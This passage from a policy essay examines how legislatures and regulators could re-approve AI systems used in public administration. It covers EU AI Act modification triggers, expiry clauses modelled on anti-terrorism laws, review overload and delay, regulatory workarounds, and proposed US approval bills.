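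This gives providers a reason to describe the first system as broadly as possible, because changes they foresee at the start will not need a new assessment later. CERRE calls the breadth of that description a strategic choice. The paper also shows that it can be unclear whether a small change needs a new assessment. In one example, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants and lowers the score needed to make the shortlist. The retailer changes no code and adds no data, yet the system may now pose different risks. Raising the value limits in the housing benefit example is the same sort of change.

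CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider, as a backstop, a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has together become a substantial modification. This would in effect be a cumulative trigger. CERRE otherwise favours leaving routine updates alone, and its paper had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, so the suggestion does not come from distrust of the industry. CERRE also warns that the check would add to companies' costs.

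None of this has been tested in practice yet. According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and benefits will apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers another reason to call a change small.

### Do expiry dates make anyone look again?

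An expiry date makes the government ask for approval again even if nobody has noticed a change. The longest experience with expiry dates comes from anti-terrorism laws, and it is not encouraging. After the attacks of September 2001, Germany gave its intelligence services new powers for five years. Parliament extended them three times and made them permanent in 2020. The US Congress set 16 sections of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two.

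One of those two sections also shows how an expiry date can help. The US government used the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress renewed it several times without the public knowing about that use. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme. When the section was next due to expire, in June 2015, its opponents let it lapse, and within two days Congress passed a law to end bulk collection. The expiry date gave the opponents bargaining power, but they needed Snowden's information to use it.

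A duty to reconsider is weaker if nothing happens when the legislature ignores it. A 1976 law requires Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each national emergency a president has declared. Congress did not vote on ending one until 2019, and presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

Members who let a security power lapse risk blame for the next attack, so these cases may overstate how readily parliaments would renew approval for claims software. But by the time that approval expired, the agency might have too few trained officials to manage without the software, leaving parliament little choice but to renew. A rule that froze the software at its current share of the work until members voted would be more credible than one that shut it off. Parliament could also require the agency to keep enough trained staff to take some of the work back.

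The pace of AI development makes it hard to choose a renewal period. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. At that rate, task length would double nearly seven times during a two-year renewal period, a roughly hundredfold increase.

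But task length does not measure authority. A benefits office can triple the share of claims its AI settles by changing one setting, while keeping the same model. It can also install a far better model and use it only for the old job. METR's estimate is therefore a poor guide to when parliament should vote on delegation, though it does suggest that members should not rely on a two-year-old description of the system.

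### Overload, delay and ways around the rule

If Congress voted every two years on each of the 445 high-impact uses that American agencies reported for 2025, it would hold more than 220 votes a year, and few members would read the files. Congress could vote once per agency instead, but members who liked one system and distrusted another would have to approve or reject both together, much as Albania's parliament could not vote on its virtual minister separately. A size threshold seems better. Parliament could vote only on systems that settle more than, for example, 50,000 cases a year, and leave the rest to the register and the minority's right to demand a vote.

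Legislators may object to too much review. In 2011 the FDA issued draft guidance on when a changed medical device needs a new application. According to Sidley (2017), a law firm, manufacturers said it would multiply the number of applications, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the draft by law. Legislators could likewise repeal an approval duty that produced hundreds of trivial bills.

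Delay can also harm the people a system serves. Almarie and colleagues report that the median 510(k) review of an AI device took 151 days in 2024, and that the median was 372 days for new kinds of device with no suitable marketed device to compare them with. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without plans approved in advance, repeated review could hold up improvements that help patients. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost of reassessment often leads European manufacturers to sell AI devices with a model that never changes. Such a model gradually loses accuracy as patients and medical practice change. A benefits agency could likewise keep a system with known errors because correcting them might require a vote.

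Votes can also become a formality, as the German statutes for tiny EU programmes show. A cumulative trigger helps by saving members' attention for larger totals. Three votes over several years on a system that decides most of a country's housing claims would at least give members something substantial to discuss, but the trigger can't make a governing majority examine the system carefully.

Any rule will also push some activity into areas it doesn't cover, much as EU governments turned to Article 122 when a unanimity requirement stood in their way. The AI Act lets providers decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares a decision. Authorities can overrule them, but only if they notice the case. Freyer and colleagues see another possible route in a proposed reform of European medical device law, which would make it easier for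 hospitals to use and share their own software. A commercial developer could supply its product through a hospital and avoid the assessment it would otherwise need. Public agencies would most likely avoid an approval duty by having an official sign every decision, so the duty has to cover decision support as well as full automation.

### Approval by a regulator

The main American proposals of late 2026 give the power of approval to a regulator instead of the legislature. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a body in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest on approval because it would require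 developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for five doublings at METR's rate.

A regulator can employ specialists and decide within weeks, which a parliament can't. The German judges in the *Kalkar* case accepted a similar division of labour when they let the authorities adjust safety standards for nuclear plants. But Congress would vote only once, on the statute that creates the regulator. After that, officials under the president would decide how much risk to accept, and voters could not hold their representatives responsible for a particular approval.

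The bills also regulate a different event, a developer's release of a model, whereas AI delegation happens when an agency decides how to use one. Of the seven changes at the housing benefit agency, such a regulator would review at most the two model updates. The agency could make the other five with an already approved model.
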